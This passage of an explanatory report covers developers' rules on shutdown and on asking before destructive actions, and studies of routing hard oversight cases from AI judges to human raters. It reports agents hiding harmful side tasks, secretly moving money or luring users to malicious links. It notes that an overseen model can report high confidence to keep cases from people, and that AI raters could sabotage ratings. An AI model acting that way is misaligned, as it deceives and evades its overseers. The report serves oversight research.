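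*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) partly solves this problem in conversations. Ordinary training rewards each reply by itself, which favours an immediate answer over a question that would lead to a better result later. CollabLLM simulates how the conversation might continue and rewards a reply for its effect on the final result. In a study with 201 people, this raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The study does not show whether the same training would make an agent stop before a destructive action, where the benefit of asking is preventing a rare harm.

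### What developers' rules say about asking

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The October 2025 version already listed controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, which puts more weight on good judgement in situations that instructions don't address.

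The new version treats shutdown differently from ordinary questions. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing it with the August version, models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or replace them, and must obey orders to pause or stop. A model's own judgement does not override their legitimate decisions, even when the model is confident, and no instruction in a conversation can cancel this rule. The model is therefore not supposed to apply the off-switch calculation to shutdown by working out whether the human's chance of being right is above 0.6. If it disagrees, it should raise its concerns through proper channels.

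Deciding when to ask still requires judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for explicit and specific permission before a model causes side effects that burden the user much more than the request implies, or that harm others beyond what social norms allow. In August nobody could override this principle, but users can now change it by explicit instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but cites an assessment generated by Anthropic's Opus model that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

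In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. The Spec rules out both ordering the cake without asking, which ignores the earlier request, and refusing outright, which reads too much into it. As Mowshowitz explains, the model may predict that a user would regret a choice, but should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

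The cake is an easy case, because the order is small and the user is there to answer. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. They are less help to an agent that reaches a moderately risky step halfway through a night's work, while its user is asleep. OpenAI adds controls outside the model's judgement for its always-on agents, called dots. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set about what a dot may do alone, and a separate check before it acts.

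Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, warns that waiting for a person can take a lot of time, and encourages Claude to keep working meanwhile or to make reversible choices. It asks for special caution with destructive actions, and says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. Similarly, in the disk-space example, the best time to ask is after the agent has the list of files and before it deletes any.

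*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026) and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that follows these rules would stop at a block even if nobody were available to ask. That protects against an agent that persists with a bad plan, but it also leaves more work unfinished when a rule blocks something harmless.

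None of these documents gives a number for how likely or how serious a harm has to be before an agent should ask, so the threshold depends on training. They also don't show how models behave. When Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used it in training, and OpenAI states in the Spec that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect it, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

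## Oversight schemes that send hard cases to people

Developers have to check what a model does to know whether it follows their rules, but models produce far more output than people can read, and much of it is hard to judge without help. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI under these conditions. A common proposal is to let AI judge the easy cases and send the hard ones to people. This is a form of deferral in which an AI rater hands decisions to a human rater, so it should help only if people judge the cases they receive better than the AI would.

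### How the designs work

In the simplest design, people rate every item on which an AI rater's confidence is below a threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search before human review. An AI judge first decides from memory whether an answer is factually correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and judges again. If it is still unsure, it gives no verdict and flags the item for human review. The method limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives. The search saves human work, but it may leave people with the questions that a web search can't settle, which are harder for them too.

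*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choosing the best of several responses. The LLM judge narrows the field to a shortlist that very probably contains the response people would prefer, then picks one or abstains. Weaker judges can handle the easy items and pass the rest to stronger ones. The guarantee is about agreement with people's preferences, so if people tend to prefer a persuasive wrong answer, a judge can satisfy it by choosing that answer.

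The labelling of preference data could be split between an AI and people in a similar way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how developers use this data to train language models. People rank a model's possible answers, the developer combines the rankings to train a reward model that can score any answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An AI labeller can do the ranking instead. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the labeller reads two answers, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a probability that each is better. A developer could keep the AI's label when one answer's probability is much higher and send the pair to people when the probabilities are close.

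Close verdicts are not always the best use of people's time, though. If the AI labeller gives 52% to one of two nearly identical summaries, a human label adds almost nothing because either choice will do. But if it gives 95% to a flattering answer that people would reject on reflection, the router doesn't send the pair to a person, and the reward model learns to favour flattery. To catch such errors, people also have to label some pairs on which the AI is confident.

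Other designs stack several layers of AI reviewers below the people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built one for medical questions, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. It works like this:

1. One AI agent reads the case and recruits reviewers with suitable roles, and another assigns them to three tiers.
2. Each reviewer gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to pass the case up.
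3. The case moves up if any reviewer in the tier recommends it or if the tier agrees on it after discussion.
4. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with feedback.
5. A last agent reads all the opinions and writes the final assessment.

The system can also ask a clinician to step in. It often did so when its agents were more than 90% confident, mostly because they rated the risk as high or critical. This is consistent with the deferral rule for unequal errors. Clinicians' feedback raised accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%. The system had scored 62% by itself in the main triage test, so the clinicians' cases or the models must have differed from those in that test, and the gain may not carry over.

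People at the top see only the cases that the lower tiers escalate. If the bottom tier escalates 80% of the dangerous cases and the middle tier escalates 80% of those, people see 64% of the dangerous cases, however careful they are. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Removing the bottom tier's reviewers reduced safety the most, and putting the strongest models in the bottom tier was nearly as safe as using them in every tier.

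### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success for confidence-based routing. The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users and asked whether each was accurate. The raters were worse at fact-checking than the AI, and the AI was worse than experts (Bridgers, 2024, *Scalable Oversight*), so the team could use trained fact-checkers to supply the correct answers.

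The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. After badly formatted attempts were discarded, the most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of remaining attempts that agreed with it became the confidence. When that share was 62% or less, the router used the majority verdict of human raters recruited online.

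The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, the human majority on 80.6%, and the combination on 89.3%. The router sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, while the AI was right on 60.5%. The formula for the gain from deferral gives the same result:

(280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 percentage points.

That is about 30 more sentences judged correctly. Each sentence had about 5.5 human ratings, and raters completed about 25 an hour, so each extra correct judgment took around two hours of human work. This could be worth the effort for a test set that a developer will use for years, but probably not for every sentence a chatbot writes.

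The AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 were in the 280 routed sentences. Even perfect human raters would therefore have left about 125 errors and raised accuracy to 93.5% at most. The team chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the gain, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences. However, a range of thresholds beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold.

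### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people on the sentences where the AI was unsure. They ran one experiment without assistance and nine with different parts of the AI's report, each with separate raters. Individual raters without assistance were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, and those shown only the AI's search results and selected quotations were right on 73.3%. No other form of assistance produced a statistically significant improvement.

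The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, at around 85%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this over-reliance. In another version, raters saw two reports that argued for opposite verdicts. They didn't over-rely on either report, but they were no more accurate than unassisted raters, perhaps because they had twice as much to read.

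With several evidence-assisted ratings for each sentence, the human majority was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, and the whole system reached 91.3%. Some of this increase may come from practice, because the team opened that round to all previous participants and compared it with unassisted ratings from the first round. A later round supports this explanation. By then, unassisted raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the routed sentences, and the system reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. In that later round, the full report with verdict and confidence lowered individual accuracy on those sentences to 70.0%.

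A developer therefore can't settle permanently on one form of assistance. These raters may have learned to find the evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations helped them little and its mistakes could do more harm.

### A smaller gain on a wider range of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried the same approach on 1,586 items from eight collections. The items included graduate-level science questions, long stories, logic puzzles, factual searches, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. The router used the model's average stated confidence in its most common answer, adjusted using held-out items.

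On the 952 test items, the AI was right on 68.9%, the human majority on 49.9%, and the best router on 69.3%. The router's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four items. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show that routing helped.

On 8.9% of items, the AI was wrong and the human majority was right, so a perfect router would have raised accuracy by almost nine points. The real routers kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of items and passed few of these cases to people. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.5), so recalibration couldn't help. One of the deception datasets, SHADE-Arena, contains records of AI agents that sometimes carry out a hidden harmful task alongside their official one. The AI misjudged about 40% of those records and remained confident.

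### Why the two studies differ

The two teams' results diverge most on the items where the AI was least confident:

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Is this sentence accurate? | Eight kinds of question |
| AI, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
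| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

On the sentences, people's accuracy fell more slowly than the AI's as its confidence dropped, which is what a confidence threshold needs to work. In the broader study, people were slightly less accurate than the AI (35.2% versus 37.7%) on the 122 of 952 test items where it was least confident. Sending all 122 to people would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

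The tasks account for much of this. Checking a sentence requires skills that many people have, such as searching the web and comparing sources. A layperson has little chance of working out an organic synthesis, and on one collection of expert questions people scored 12.5% and the AI 19.3%. Handing a question to a person doesn't help when both would get it wrong. The fact-checking question also had only two possible verdicts after the team grouped the ratings, so even a guess would correct half of the AI's errors, while a guess among ten options would rarely correct one.

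The studies also measured confidence and chose thresholds differently. Jain and colleagues studied a single task and counted how often separate searches led to the same verdict, while Xu and colleagues used stated confidence across very different tasks. Xu and colleagues also tested their thresholds on new items, which is a harder test. Their raters could consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have made the raters' errors more like the model's. Because the studies differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

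The later study *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* removes one possible explanation, that people were too far behind the AI. It used 3,957 items chosen to resemble real oversight work, on which people and AI were about equally good. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and the majority of three human raters on 62.5%. The human majority alone was right on 12.7%, and Sonnet alone on 15.5%. A perfect router between the two would have reached 78.0%.

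Across 260 combinations of data set, confidence signal, calibration method and human–AI pairing, the routers still averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the AI and the people did better. That average overstates the routers' performance, because it uses the routing rule that did best on the test items in each combination.

A router helps here only if it gains more from human corrections than it loses by replacing the AI's right answers with human mistakes. Suppose it uses the human answer on 60% of the items where only people are right and on 40% of those where only Sonnet is right. It then gains 0.60 × 12.7, or 7.6 points, and loses 0.40 × 15.5, or 6.2. The net gain is 1.4 points, even though the router chooses correctly on 60% of the items where the choice matters. If it chose at random, it would lose a net 1.4 points.

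### Two answers, or many small questions

Both broader studies also tried to make people better at the hard items. Xu and colleagues showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individual raters' accuracy on the low-confidence items from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from items the AI had got right, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the AI had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. When the AI was wrong, raters still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. A rater who copies a right answer from the AI adds nothing, because the router could have taken that answer from the AI directly. The whole system did no better with this assistance than without it.

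*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found a clearer harm when people were shown three candidate answers in random order without confidence scores. On questions Sonnet had got wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without assistance and 20.6% with it. On questions Sonnet had got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed that people were correcting far fewer errors. The comparison was not randomised, and the assistant couldn't search the web, which the benchmarked model could do on some tasks, so other differences may have contributed.

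In Xu and colleagues' version of subtask delegation, the AI breaks a question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and answers each with a confidence score. People answer those where its confidence is below 0.8, and the AI combines everything into a final answer. On factual questions that required several searches, this method was 55% accurate, compared with 45% for unassisted people and 30% for the AI alone. People could look up missing facts one at a time, and the AI could put them together. The test had only 20 such questions, so the ten-point gain over unassisted people amounts to two questions.

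Delegation got only one of 12 science questions right when they required considering many constraints together, and it got all 17 items in the three deception collections wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The delegating AI divided this into ten questions about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away, none of which asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The delegating AI wrote 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments, answered them all confidently and sent none to people.

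The people in that second case had no chance to notice the theft because the AI had already selected the questions. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the AI to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages marked. They tested neither idea in their study.

### Are the AI's hardest cases even harder for people?

Sending hard cases to people assumes that people can still judge them, but in two sets of results, human raters also failed on most of the cases that the AI got wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the human majority was right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong. In Xu and colleagues' data, people corrected about 30% of the AI's errors.

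Deferral can still be useful despite this. If Sonnet is right on a share p of a group of cases, and people's accuracy depends only on whether Sonnet is right, then people are right on 0.76p + 0.37(1 − p) of the group. This is more than p whenever p is below about 61%. When raters see the three candidate answers on screen, the limit falls to about 56%, so they can improve on Sonnet in fewer groups of cases. Assuming that people's accuracy depends only on whether Sonnet is right is optimistic, because questions on which Sonnet is unsure are probably hard for people even when Sonnet happens to be right. The routers' poor results suggest that this happens often.

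As models improve, the groups of cases on which laypeople beat them will probably shrink. GPT-5-mini and the Gemini 1.5 Pro model used in the fact-checker are already well behind today's best models. Experts might do much better than the raters in these studies, but the studies didn't test this, and experts have less time to give.

### Reasons to keep people involved

One reply is that people and AI have different blind spots, and there is good evidence for this. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found a correlation of about 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, compared with 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini. Always picking the better answer would have scored 78% to 79% when choosing between a model and people, but 75% when choosing between the two models. Human raters can therefore add something that a second AI rater would not, even if the second AI is more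 accurate than they are.

In one deception collection, Xu and colleagues also found that people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as disguised links. A router could therefore assign cases by type instead of by confidence. But the team found these patterns by reading a small number of disagreements after the fact, so they may not hold elsewhere. In the later study, a router based on content found more of the human corrections than one based on the AI's consistency, but it also overrode more of the AI's right answers.

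Another reply, from Jain and colleagues, is that people are by definition more accurate than AI on matters of human preference. A reader commenting on a post about the project by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues objects that people give different answers in different contexts and may disagree with their earlier answers on reflection. An AI might then predict a person's considered view better than the person's first response does.

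The strength of this objection depends on what a human label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes extension, evidence and authority. If a label is only evidence about what people value, a good enough predictor could replace the person who gives it. If people have the authority to settle the question, a correct prediction can't replace their decision, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election. That is a reason to let people decide some cases even when routing by accuracy would send them none. This reason applies to what an assistant should say about a contested moral issue, but not to whether a sentence about strawberries is true.

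People can also take responsibility for a decision, and Jain and colleagues add that society has long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against people who abuse that trust. An AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and society has much less experience of guarding against that. But responsibility is useful only if the responsible person can affect the outcome. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a review that just records a rejection from one that prevents the action. If the software ships despite a recorded rejection, the reviewer can take the blame but has not prevented any harm. None of these studies measured whether responsibility makes reviewers more accurate, and the bonus in the fact-checking experiment did not improve overall accuracy.

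Breaking hard cases into parts may help people handle them, but the evidence so far is weak and mixed. This approach worked on questions made of separate facts but failed on deception, which matters most for safety. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a similar method using Gemini raised overall human accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that Gemini alone got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one collection of questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

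### Requirements for a scheme that works

Before sending a kind of case to people, a developer should have both the people and the AI judge a sample of those cases under real working conditions. If the people don't do better than the AI, the scheme needs different people, better assistance or another reason for involving them, such as a question of value. The developer should set the threshold for handing over a case using one sample, and use another to measure the scheme's gain over whichever does better alone, the AI or the people.

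Low confidence shouldn't be the only reason to refer a case. In the fact-checking study, the AI's confidence was above the threshold for more than half of its errors. Kim and colleagues' system also refers cases by risk, and random audits can catch confident errors that no other signal finds. A router should not depend only on the overseen model's self-report, because a model that misjudges or conceals its own behaviour can report high confidence and keep the case away from people.

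People should see the source material and enough of the case to judge it as a whole. For hard factual items, the best evidence supports showing quotations without the AI's verdict. Asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice is also promising, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* recommends testing it. On deception tasks, somebody has to judge directly whether the system is behaving suspiciously. Any test of assistance should report human accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, because overall accuracy can hide a drop in how many of the AI's errors people correct.

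The developer should repeat these measurements when the model changes or the raters gain experience. In the fact-checking study, assistance that was useful at first stopped helping within a few rounds. The developer should also test the deferral message, since clinicians missed more treatments when an AI withheld its opinion than when they worked without AI. The system must refer no more cases than people can review carefully, and a reviewer's rejection must stop the action.

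### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components in some regulated products. The degree of oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

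The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice faults, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police, migration and border uses.

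These duties do not apply yet. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 does not generally require a person to review every decision, so it leaves room for systems that close easy cases on their own. It covers high-risk systems in use, so it doesn't directly govern how a developer divides training labels between people and AI. Jain and colleagues describe complementarity as a requirement for effective oversight under the Article, but its text doesn't require people to make the system more accurate. A provider could give overseers every power the Article lists and still find that they rarely correct the AI. The raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers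 could reject all of them, but they corrected fewer of its errors than raters who saw none.
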